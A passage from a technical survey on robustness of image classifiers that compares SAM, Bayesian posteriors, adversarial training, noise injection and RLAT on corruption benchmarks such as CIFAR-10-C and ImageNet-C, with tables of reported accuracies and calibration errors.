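Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, prove a more specific connection. They start with a Gaussian posterior that has mean m and the same variance σ² for every weight. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the Bayesian loss for m closely resembles SAM's:

- Bayes: E over v ~ N(0, σ²I) of L(m + v) + (κ/2)‖m‖²
- SAM: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(m + v) + (κ/2)‖m‖²

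The constant κ comes from the prior and acts as weight decay.

To get from one to the other, they treat the expected negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's first and second moments. This function is usually not convex. They replace it with the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it, called the Fenchel biconjugate. Computing the biconjugate involves a search for the Gaussian that maximises a certain average. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so the best choice is a Gaussian that shrinks onto the single worst setting of the weights. The average thus becomes a maximum, and the relaxed loss for m is

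max over v of [ L(m + v) − ‖v‖²/(2σ²) ] + (κ′/2)‖m‖²

plus a term that doesn't depend on m. Since the biconjugate is a lower bound on the negative loss, the new loss is an upper bound on the expected one. "Optimal" means that no convex bound is tighter.

Möllenhoff and Khan state in Theorem 2 that for every ρ and κ there are values of σ and κ′ for which SAM's loss and the relaxed loss have the same minimisers. They assume that SAM's perturbation has the full length ρ at a stationary point. The assumption fails if the loss has a local maximum inside the ball, which they consider unlikely near a flat minimum.

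The proof compares the conditions that the worst perturbation v satisfies in each problem. In the relaxed loss, v equals σ² times the gradient at m + v. In SAM, v points in the direction of that gradient and has length ρ. The two agree if σ² is ρ divided by the length of the gradient, so the matching σ depends on where training ends and nobody can choose it beforehand. The argument also matches stationary points one at a time, and two whose gradients have different lengths would need different values of σ, so it proves slightly less than the theorem states.

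If the loss is locally linear with slope a, random noise moves it up as often as down, so the expected change is 0, but the relaxed loss rises by σ²‖a‖²/2. This is the maximum of a·v − ‖v‖²/(2σ²), reached at the step v = σ²a, which has length σ²‖a‖. If ‖a‖ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the step has length 0.02 and the relaxed loss rises by 0.02. SAM with ρ = 0.02 takes the same step but doesn't subtract the penalty, so its loss rises by 0.04. The tilted loss of Li and colleagues, with Gaussian noise and t = 1, rises by the same σ²‖a‖²/2 as the relaxed loss.

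The relaxation therefore restores the first-order term that the Bayesian average cancels. The practical effect depends on the problem. In a logistic regression with two weights, Möllenhoff and Khan found that the original and relaxed objectives led to very similar posteriors. They also used the connection to build a version of SAM that learns a variance for each weight. A ResNet-18 trained with this version reached 80.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 78.7% with ordinary SAM.

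### The adversary in Bayesian inference

Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, show that Bayesian inference involves a maximisation, without using any relaxation. They view the posterior as the solution of a minimisation problem and derive the problem's Fenchel dual, a game against an adversary who changes the loss function. The prior determines the penalty for each change.

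A standard identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how this works. Bayesian inference chooses q to minimise the average loss plus KL(q ‖ p), and this sum equals

max over φ of { E over θ ~ q of [ ℓ(θ) + φ(θ) ] − log E over θ ~ p of exp φ(θ) }

The adversary adds φ(θ) to the loss of each parameter setting θ, and the last term is its penalty for doing so. The penalty for raising the loss by 1 is 0.62 on settings with a prior probability of 0.5, but only 0.017 on settings with a prior probability of 0.01. If a posterior puts a lot of weight on settings with low prior probability, the adversary can therefore raise its average loss a lot for a small penalty.

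Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayes-like procedures are "adversarially robust", but their adversary changes the loss assigned to each setting of the weights, not the input images. Möllenhoff and Khan also note that the result doesn't cover methods like SAM. Neither theorem therefore implies that a Bayesian network resists FGSM, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Bayes* that Bayesian neural networks are highly susceptible to attacks on their inputs.

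One way to protect a Bayesian model against such attacks is to include the attack in its loss. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) does this for linear regression. Its posterior still averages over weights, but the loss being averaged is the worst case over input perturbations, which has a closed form for these models. The maximum over inputs has to be added separately because averaging over weights doesn't produce it. In experiments on real and synthetic data, this posterior was more robust than the ordinary one.

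### From robust weights to robust inputs

SAM might still give some protection against changes to the input, because each layer combines its weights with its input. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) considers a linear layer that computes Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the layer's output, and changing the weights by V adds Vx. If the later layers tolerate one of these shifts, they may tolerate the other.

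They analysed a linear classifier with one robust feature and n weak features. The robust feature is usually right and small changes can't flip it, while each weak feature has an average value of η in the direction of the correct class. Adversarial training with an L∞ limit of ε multiplies the relative weight of the robust feature by η/(η − ε). SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by about 1 + (2/3)ρ². The effect of adversarial training grows in proportion to ε, while SAM's grows with the square of its radius. If η is 0.1, adversarial training with ε = 0.001 raises the relative weight by 1%, and SAM needs a radius of about 0.12 to do the same. Because ε limits changes to inputs and ρ limits changes to weights, the difference in how the effects grow is more informative than the ratio of 120 between the two values.

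Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the direction of this result. A small residual network trained with ordinary gradient descent classified 31.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an L2 limit of 32/255. SAM raised this to 51.8%, and adversarial training under an L2 limit reached 84.8%. Accuracy on clean images was 94.5%, 94.7% and 89.2% respectively. The attack's L2 limit was only a quarter of the one used in adversarial training, so these figures don't show how SAM would do against larger perturbations. SAM's benefit also varied between architectures. In a separate comparison, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points on the small residual network, but by only 2.4 on a wider one and 2.9 on a vision transformer.

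## Does adversarial training protect against common corruptions?

Adversarial training can protect a network against common corruptions, but it works best with much smaller perturbations than those normally used to defend against attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, training on tiny worst-case perturbations raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. On larger images the gain was about one point, and ImageNet networks trained against larger perturbations did worse than those trained without any. Accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images fell in almost every experiment.

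### The conflicting early results

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD with ε = 8/255. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. A network trained on images with random Gaussian noise did about as well, at 81.2%. The averages leave out Gaussian noise, but the adversarially trained network also gained on other kinds of noise, such as shot noise, where it scored 82.8% and the ordinary network scored 59.3%.

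At the highest severity, however, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% on contrast. Ford and colleagues still concluded that adversarial and corruption robustness generally improve together, partly because of a theoretical link between adversarial examples and errors under Gaussian noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-C (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020). They tested two networks that other groups had trained against L∞ attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

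| Network and training | ImageNet-C | Without noise types | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 39.2 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 45.0 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

Fog and contrast accounted for about half of the total loss for both networks. On the other 13 corruptions, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 6 points worse than the standard one. It was also about 15 points worse on clean images (60.5% accuracy against 75.2%), which is more than enough to explain the 6-point gap.

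Results on MNIST-C, a corruption benchmark for handwritten digits, were also negative. Adversarial training lowered the average accuracy of one network from 86.9% to 75.6%, and two other robust networks lost 5.7 and 2.8 points. In the first network, accuracy on brightened digits fell from 88% to 27%, while accuracy in fog rose from 50% to 63%. Ford and colleagues explain that an MNIST network can resist small changes by applying a threshold to each pixel, which turns greys into black or white. This works because the digits are already nearly black and white. Thresholding probably explains the failure on brightened digits too, since a bright enough background would cross the threshold.

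In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested whether robustness to one type of attack carries over to others. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against attacks with various norm limits, then attacked the networks with elastic distortions and JPEG artefacts. Adversarial training often helped against these, but the benefit didn't carry over between all types of attack, and training against one type sometimes made a network weaker against another.

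Rusak and colleagues saw a contradiction between Kang and colleagues' results and their own, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-152 lost 3.9 points on elastic distortion and 2.5 on JPEG compression. But the two findings may both be right, because Kang and colleagues optimised their distortions against each network, whereas ImageNet-C applies the same distortions to every network. A network can improve on the worst distortions and get slightly worse on typical ones.

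### The size of the perturbation

Many of the negative results came from networks trained with an ε chosen to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead trained their own networks and tuned ε for accuracy on corruptions. A ResNet-18 scored 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C with standard training, 82.7% with L∞ adversarial training at ε = 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. With an L2 limit, the best result was 83.4%, at ε = 0.1. A larger network improved by a similar amount, from 75.6% to 85.5%.

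The next table shows accuracy in per cent for several L2 limits.

| Test images | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
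| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

Kireev and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes in the image, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images, and a network that gets a clean image wrong will usually get the corrupted version wrong too. At the best settings, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to about 93.5%. At larger ε, the lost accuracy outweighs the extra robustness. The best ε also depends on the corruption: it is about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while for fog and contrast any adversarial training is harmful.

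The best perturbations for training are very small. An L2 size of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The benchmark corruptions have average L2 sizes from 0.4, for the mildest defocus blur, to 13, for the strongest brightening. Training against worst-case changes can therefore improve accuracy on changes up to a hundred times larger, if those changes weren't chosen to fool the network. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest errors further from an image also moves errors in typical directions further away, as happens with Gaussian noise, but they don't prove this for blur or compression.

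The gain nearly disappeared on larger images. On ImageNet-100-C, which uses every tenth ImageNet class, accuracy rose from 47.5% with standard training to 47.7% with adversarial training under an L∞ limit and 48.4% under an L2 limit. Clean accuracy was between 86.3% and 86.6% in all three cases. Tuning ε therefore avoided the large losses that Rusak and colleagues had found, but it didn't reproduce the gains on CIFAR-10-C.

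Kireev and colleagues tuned ε on the test corruptions, which could have inflated their results. When they chose ε again using only the four extra corruption types, they got the same test accuracies.

They also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident on average but right only 75% of the time has a gap of 15 points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over groups of images with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, this error fell from 16.6% with standard training to 10.8% with the L∞ limit and 10.5% with the L2 limit. On ImageNet-100-C, it fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with the L2 limit but rose to 12.4% with the L∞ limit.

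A lower calibration error doesn't always mean a better classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error kept falling as ε grew, even after accuracy started to decline. A network that gave every class the same probability would have no calibration error on a balanced test set, because its confidence would match its accuracy.

### Gaussian noise and the role of clean images

Training on Gaussian noise, the obvious alternative to adversarial training, works better when the network is also trained on clean images. Kireev and colleagues found that adding noise to every training image gave 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while adding it to only half of them gave 85.0%, more than adversarial training with either norm.

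Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has an L2 size close to σ√d in an image with d values. For σ = 0.05 and d = 3,072, that is 2.77, and it varies by only about 0.04 between draws. If every training image is noisy, almost all of them are about this far from their clean versions, and the training loss doesn't measure how the network performs on closer images. On 1,000 test images, the network's loss was lowest at a noise level just below 0.05 and rose at higher and lower levels. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. Mixing in clean images largely prevents it, and the best σ then doubles to 0.1.

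Adversarial training didn't have this problem, and mixing in clean images didn't help. Kireev and colleagues point out that the adversarial training loss covers the whole ball of allowed changes, not just its surface. However, their one-step attack always produces a change of the full size ε, so these training images also lie on the surface. They also suggest a simpler reason, which seems more convincing. A change of size 0.1 is so much smaller than one of size 2.77 that the network stays accurate on clean images anyway.

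The comparison between noise training and adversarial training is also uneven because three of the 15 test corruptions are noise. The table below therefore includes an average over the other 12, calculated from the accuracies Kireev and colleagues report for each corruption. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | All 15 | 12 without noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
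| Gradient penalty | 93.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 68.1 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 88.2 | 68.6 |

When the noise corruptions were excluded, adversarial training and the better version of noise training gave almost the same average robustness, even though their losses are different.

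The second row adds an explicit penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the input. Noise training and adversarial training both act roughly like this penalty when the perturbations are very small, so the row shows how much of their benefit the penalty alone can provide. It accounts for less than half of the gain from adversarial training, and hardly any of the gain outside the noise corruptions. The perturbations that work best must therefore improve robustness in some way that a gradient penalty at the clean image doesn't.

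*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarial images. Each type has its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch. The network uses only the clean layers at test time. In the tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp lost only 0.3 points on fog and had the best average outside the noise corruptions. (Its published accuracies for the individual corruptions average 83.2%, slightly more than the 82.9% given for all 15, so its actual lead may be a little smaller than reported.) It was weaker on noise, which left it almost level with ordinary L∞ adversarial training overall.

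### Why fog and contrast are different

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form the smooth shading and high frequencies form fine texture and sharp edges. Yin and colleagues found that Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both improve robustness to corruptions concentrated in the high frequencies but reduce robustness to those concentrated in the low frequencies.

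Pixel noise has equal power at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network can become more robust to it by relying more on low frequencies. This should also help with blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mostly damage fine detail. It should reduce accuracy in fog, which covers the image with smooth haze.

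Lowering the contrast also changes the image mostly at low frequencies. It moves every pixel towards the image's mean. If the mean is 0.5 and the contrast falls to 30%, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.59 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.41. Each pixel changes by −0.7 times its distance from the mean, so the change has the same pattern as the photograph, which is mostly low-frequency.

The CIFAR-10-C results mostly fit this pattern. L2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 76.7% to 89.9% on pixelated images and from 79.7% to 86.0% on zoom blur. But accuracy on foggy images fell steadily as ε, the maximum perturbation size used in training, increased.

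Brightness doesn't fit this pattern as well. Brightening adds a similar amount to every pixel, which is about as low-frequency as a change can be, and at the highest severity it alters CIFAR-10 images more than fog does. Yet adversarial training at the best ε lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on brightness, compared with 11.0 on fog. This may be because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, whereas brightening mostly preserves them. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small differences, and in a foggy image the object's pixels may differ only slightly from one another and from the background.

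Blur on ImageNet is another exception. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur from 38.7% to 21.4%, a slightly larger drop than on clean images. Under the frequency account, accuracy on blur should rise, or at least fall less than accuracy on clean images.

### Learning the worst noise distribution

Two methods combine random noise with a search for the worst case. The first, adversarial noise training, comes from Rusak and colleagues. Instead of finding the worst change to each image, it finds the noise distribution that is worst for the network on average:

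min over ω, max over φ of E over (x, y) of E over δ ~ p_φ of ℓ(ω, x + δ, y)

Here p_φ is the noise distribution, and φ are the weights of a small generator network that produces it. The generator transforms each pixel's value in Gaussian noise separately, so it can change the shape of the distribution but can't create spatial patterns. The noise has a fixed L2 size, so the generator can't simply make it stronger. The adversary has far less freedom than in FGSM, because the distribution must be the same for every image and the noise is sampled without using the image or its gradient.

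The learned noise was much more damaging than Gaussian noise. It fooled a standard ResNet-50 on half of the test images with an L2 change of 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues then alternated between training the classifier and training the generator. In each batch, half of the images were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier generators, to keep the classifier robust to that noise too. A second version of the generator could link the noise in neighbouring pixels within 3 by 3 patches, so the noise looked a little like snow.

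| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise, separate pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Learned noise, 3 by 3 patches | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| 3 by 3 patches and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from well-tuned Gaussian noise. Learning the distribution added another 1.7 points on the full benchmark but only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise, where the version with patches added nothing. The best result also used stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the style of other pictures.

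These networks mostly avoided the problem with fog and contrast. The Gaussian-trained network lost about two points on fog and none on contrast, and the network trained on the first version of learned noise lost two on fog and gained four on contrast. The networks were still only modestly protected against real attacks. With an L∞ limit of 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit step, accuracy was 18.1% for the standard network, 28.6% after training on learned noise and 58.5% after adversarial training.

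### Worst-case changes to the hidden layers

The second hybrid is the adversarial counterpart of random noise on hidden units. Kireev and colleagues started from LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in several layers of a network. LPIPS tracked a network's error rate on most corruptions better than L2 distance did. Training against the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because each candidate image has to pass through the network again to check its distance.

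Their shortcut is to change the activations directly. If g₁, …, g_L are the stages of the network, the attacker solves

max over δ₁, …, δ_L of ℓ( g_L( … g₁(x + δ₁) … + δ_L ), y ), with ‖δₗ‖₂ ≤ εₗ for each layer

The original problem allows only activations that some altered image could produce, and the shortcut drops this requirement. Trinh and colleagues start with random changes to the hidden units and assume that some input would produce them. Kireev and colleagues don't need such an input because they train directly on the changed activations.

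The attack takes one gradient step, as in FGSM, and perturbs the input and several hidden layers at once. Kireev and colleagues call the method relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). Training a CIFAR-10 network with RLAT took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for an earlier method based on LPIPS.

RLAT scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 83.4% and 48.4% for L2 adversarial training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs, so the 0.7-point gain on CIFAR-10-C is probably real, but the 0.4-point gain on ImageNet-100-C might not be. Perturbing hidden layers in the worst direction therefore adds a little to the benefit of perturbing the input. Like ordinary adversarial training, RLAT lost about 12 points on fog and 14 on contrast.

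RLAT was more useful when combined with data augmentation. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100-C. With a stronger version of AugMix, which also penalises inconsistent predictions, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.6% and from 59.3% to 61.1%. The worst-case perturbations evidently provide a benefit that the augmentations don't, although AugMix alone did better than RLAT alone on both benchmarks.

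### Larger and newer models

The most direct recent test concerns LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model to describe pictures. Its usual encoder, CLIP, learned to match images with captions from the web. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares ordinary CLIP with FARE and Sim-CLIP, two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples with ε = 4/255. Ordinary CLIP gave the best captions under every type of corruption. With the fine-tuned encoders, caption quality dropped by more than 50% on snow, frost, blur, noise and fog.

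Under attack, however, FARE did better than ordinary CLIP. With an attack limit of 4/255, ordinary CLIP's score on a standard measure of caption quality fell from 126 on clean images to 4, while FARE's fell from 117 to 35. The corruption results agree with Rusak and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks also did worse than ordinary ones on most corruptions. They don't contradict Kireev and colleagues, because the training ε was four times the value that had worked best on CIFAR-10-C.

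There is some evidence that ε still matters in large models, although it comes from unusual photographs, not corruptions. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Ordinary CLIP classified 70.8% correctly. After FARE's adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy was 40.6% with ε = 2/255 and 23.7% with ε = 4/255.

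Wang and colleagues suspect that short fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the model lose part of what it learned from the web, so they used adversarial examples throughout pre-training. Their model, ΔCLIP, reached 46.1% on ImageNet-A, well below ordinary CLIP. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions of objects, it scored 91.3%, against 87.8% for ordinary CLIP. However, ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on different data, so adversarial pre-training may not explain the higher score.

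Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise found that the effect of adversarial training depends on the encoder it starts from. Adversarial training made a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked images, but it helped when the encoder had already undergone large-scale adversarial pre-training. These results are about attacks, so they don't establish whether such encoders are also more robust to blur or fog.

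Three other recent papers provide less evidence on this question than their use of the word "adversarial" suggests. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the word for fine-tuning on ordinary blur and Gaussian noise, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for fine-tuning on images covered with geometric masks. Neither method involves a search for the worst change. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses real adversarial training and reports gains on CIFAR-10-C, but those gains are relative to other adversarially trained networks.

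Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models on six kinds of altered images, including ImageNet-C. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of correct answers that the alterations turned into errors. A tenfold increase in training data went with a drop of only about 3 points. There is also little sign on public leaderboards that adversarial training is the best way to make models robust to corruptions. The top RobustBench entries for corruptions that Siedel and colleagues examined in 2025 relied on rule-based data augmentation.

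## Does noise inside the network protect against common corruptions?

Multiplicative noise inside a network usually makes it somewhat more robust to common corruptions. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with random noise multiplying every weight had an error about three percentage points lower than one trained with dropout. On smaller images, the gain extended to every corruption type, including fog and low contrast, where adversarial training reduces robustness. Averaging over an accurate Bayesian posterior for the weights often has the opposite effect, and can leave a network far less robust than ordinary training does.

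### Keeping the noise from shrinking

Ordinary variational training tends to reduce the noise in a node-based network. Starting with a lot of noise is a poor remedy, because the gradients then vary so much that training slows down. In 2022 Trinh and colleagues instead added a reward for noise to the training objective. The reward is the entropy H[q], which measures how spread out the distribution q over the multipliers Z is, and the user sets its weight γ:

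E_q[ log p(D | θ, Z) ] − KL( q ‖ p ) + γ H[q] + log p(θ)

Here θ stands for the fixed weights, and the last term acts as weight decay. The divergence KL(q ‖ p) already contains −H[q], so the entropy has a total weight of γ + 1.

A single multiplier shows the effect. Suppose that noise of variance σ² lowers the average log-likelihood by hσ²/2, and that the prior has standard deviation s. The best variance is then

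σ² = (γ + 1) / (h + 1/s²)

With s = 0.3 and h = 89, the standard deviation is 0.1 at γ = 0 and 0.2 at γ = 3.

Fitting q to a flattened posterior, the original raised to the power 1/(γ + 1), gives the same objective. At γ = 1 this is a square root, so a setting that was 100 times as probable as another becomes only 10 times as probable. Researchers call a flattened posterior "hot", because heat in physics spreads a system over more states, and call a posterior sharper than the original "cold".

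Trinh and colleagues varied γ for VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. As γ rose, performance on clean and corrupted images first improved and then declined. The best γ was higher for more severe corruptions, so a network tuned for them gives up some performance on clean images. They attribute this trade-off to the network having less capacity left for clean images when it must handle more varied noise.

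Noise drawn from a mixture of four Gaussians gave better results on corrupted images than noise from a single Gaussian, with no real difference on clean images. Multiplying only the units' outputs by noise worked about as well as multiplying both inputs and outputs, and slightly better than multiplying only the inputs.

Another of their experiments suggests that noise makes memorising harder in general. They gave some CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained a ResNet-18. As γ rose, the loss on the wrong labels grew much faster than the loss on the correct ones, and the network did better on clean test images. The noise could therefore improve performance on corrupted images without resembling the corruptions.

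### The benchmarks of 2022

Trinh and colleagues compared their networks with three other methods. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights the optimiser passes through late in training and averages predictions over samples from it. cSG-HMC also samples weights by adding noise to the training steps while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. ASAM trains a single network against worst-case changes to its weights. The test used all 19 corruption types, with 25 runs per method. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

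| Dataset | Best under corruption | Node-based, training hours | SWAG, hours | ASAM, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Node-based | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Node-based | 15.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

The node-based networks took four times as long to train as SWAG because each training step averaged over four draws of the noise. The comparison was between single models, or between ensembles of five. An ensemble of four SWAG models would have taken about as long to train as one node-based network, and might have been a stronger baseline.

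The results also depended on the architecture. With VGG16 instead of ResNet-18, the node-based networks predicted better probabilities under corruption than the other methods, but their accuracy was about the same.

On CIFAR-100, the node-based networks were less well calibrated than the others on clean images. As the corruptions became more severe, the other methods' calibration error rose quickly, while the node-based networks' error stayed limited. This is useful if corrupted images are the main concern, because well-calibrated confidence helps identify predictions that may be wrong and need checking.

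### Why accurate Bayesian posteriors do worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that a more accurate Bayesian approximation did worse on unfamiliar data, even though cruder approximations had a good reputation for handling it. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is accurate enough to serve as a reference but so slow that even small networks took hours on eight graphics processors.

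They compared the result with a MAP network, which uses only the most probable setting of the weights. Ordinary training with weight decay finds approximately this setting. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 beat the MAP network by more than 5 percentage points, but on the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network scored 44% and the MAP network scored 69%.

The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, where some pixels near the border are black in every training image. The weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data provide no information about the weight, and its posterior equals its prior. In MAP training, weight decay shrinks the weight to zero, but each posterior sample gives it a random value.

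Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3 and test noise raises a black pixel to 0.5. The pixel then adds a random amount to each neuron, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For a hundred such pixels, the standard deviation of the total is 1.5. Averaging over samples doesn't remove this disturbance, because the later layers are non-linear. These pixels have no effect on the MAP network.

Izmailov and colleagues proved the same for any linear dependence among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The difference keeps its prior distribution, and any corruption that makes the pixels unequal makes it affect the network's output. Convolutional layers have the same weakness when the small patches they process are linearly dependent.

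An experiment on MNIST supports this. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least damaged the Bayesian network but hardly affected the MAP network. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two networks were about equally robust.

The theory also predicts which corruptions do the most damage. Pixel noise breaks nearly every linear dependence, and it was among the worst corruptions for the Bayesian networks. Shifting an image leaves the dependencies within small patches intact, and convolutional Bayesian networks handled shifts well.

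Brightness and fog on MNIST required an additional explanation. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. If that change is large and negative, the next rectifier outputs zero everywhere. A prior that pulled the sum of each filter's weights towards zero greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions. A different prior, with little variance in directions where the training images don't vary, raised a convolutional network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but barely helped on brightness and fog.

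### What fixed weights change

Trinh and colleagues argue that node-based networks avoid the problem because they keep a single value for each weight. The multiplier on an always-black pixel keeps its prior distribution, or a wider one when γ is above zero, but it multiplies a weight that training has driven towards zero, so the product stays close to zero.

When two pixels are always equal, it matters whether noise multiplies a unit's inputs or its output. Suppose training gives both pixels a weight of 0.4 into some unit, so that the unit does not respond to any difference between them. Noise on the unit's output multiplies both weights by the same number, so the unit still does not respond to the difference. Noise on the inputs multiplies each weight separately, which might turn them into 0.48 and 0.36 and make the unit respond slightly to the difference. This could be one reason output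 multipliers did better on corrupted images, although nobody has tested it.

The argument also reconciles two findings about temperature. Izmailov and colleagues found that cold posteriors over weights helped on noisy images but made little difference on average. Cooling such a posterior reduces the random values on directions the data don't determine. Trinh and colleagues found that hot posteriors over multipliers helped, and heating these adds noise mainly where the network already has sizeable weights.

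Mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian noise, falls in between. It can't fix the sum of two weights while leaving their difference free, so it avoids most of the problem, except for pixels that are always black. The table shows results from Izmailov and colleagues for a fully connected network on MNIST, as accuracy in per cent. The last row is the average over the six corruptions.

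| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Canny edges | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Average of the six corruptions | 64.6 | 67.0 | 52.5 |

The cruder approximation is more robust than the accurate one on all six corruptions. Its advantage over the MAP network comes entirely from brightness, stripes and edges, and it is worse than the MAP network on noise, blur and changes of scale.

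### Dropout and ensembles under corruption

Keeping dropout on at test time and averaging many predictions can also give an approximate Bayesian average. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) on 16 corruption types at five severities, using a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

The main measure was the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better. If a network gives 0.8 to the true class and 0.2 to another, its score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The table shows the median Brier score and median expected calibration error (ECE) over the corrupted test sets.

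| Method | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Brier, ImageNet | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.127 | 0.102 |
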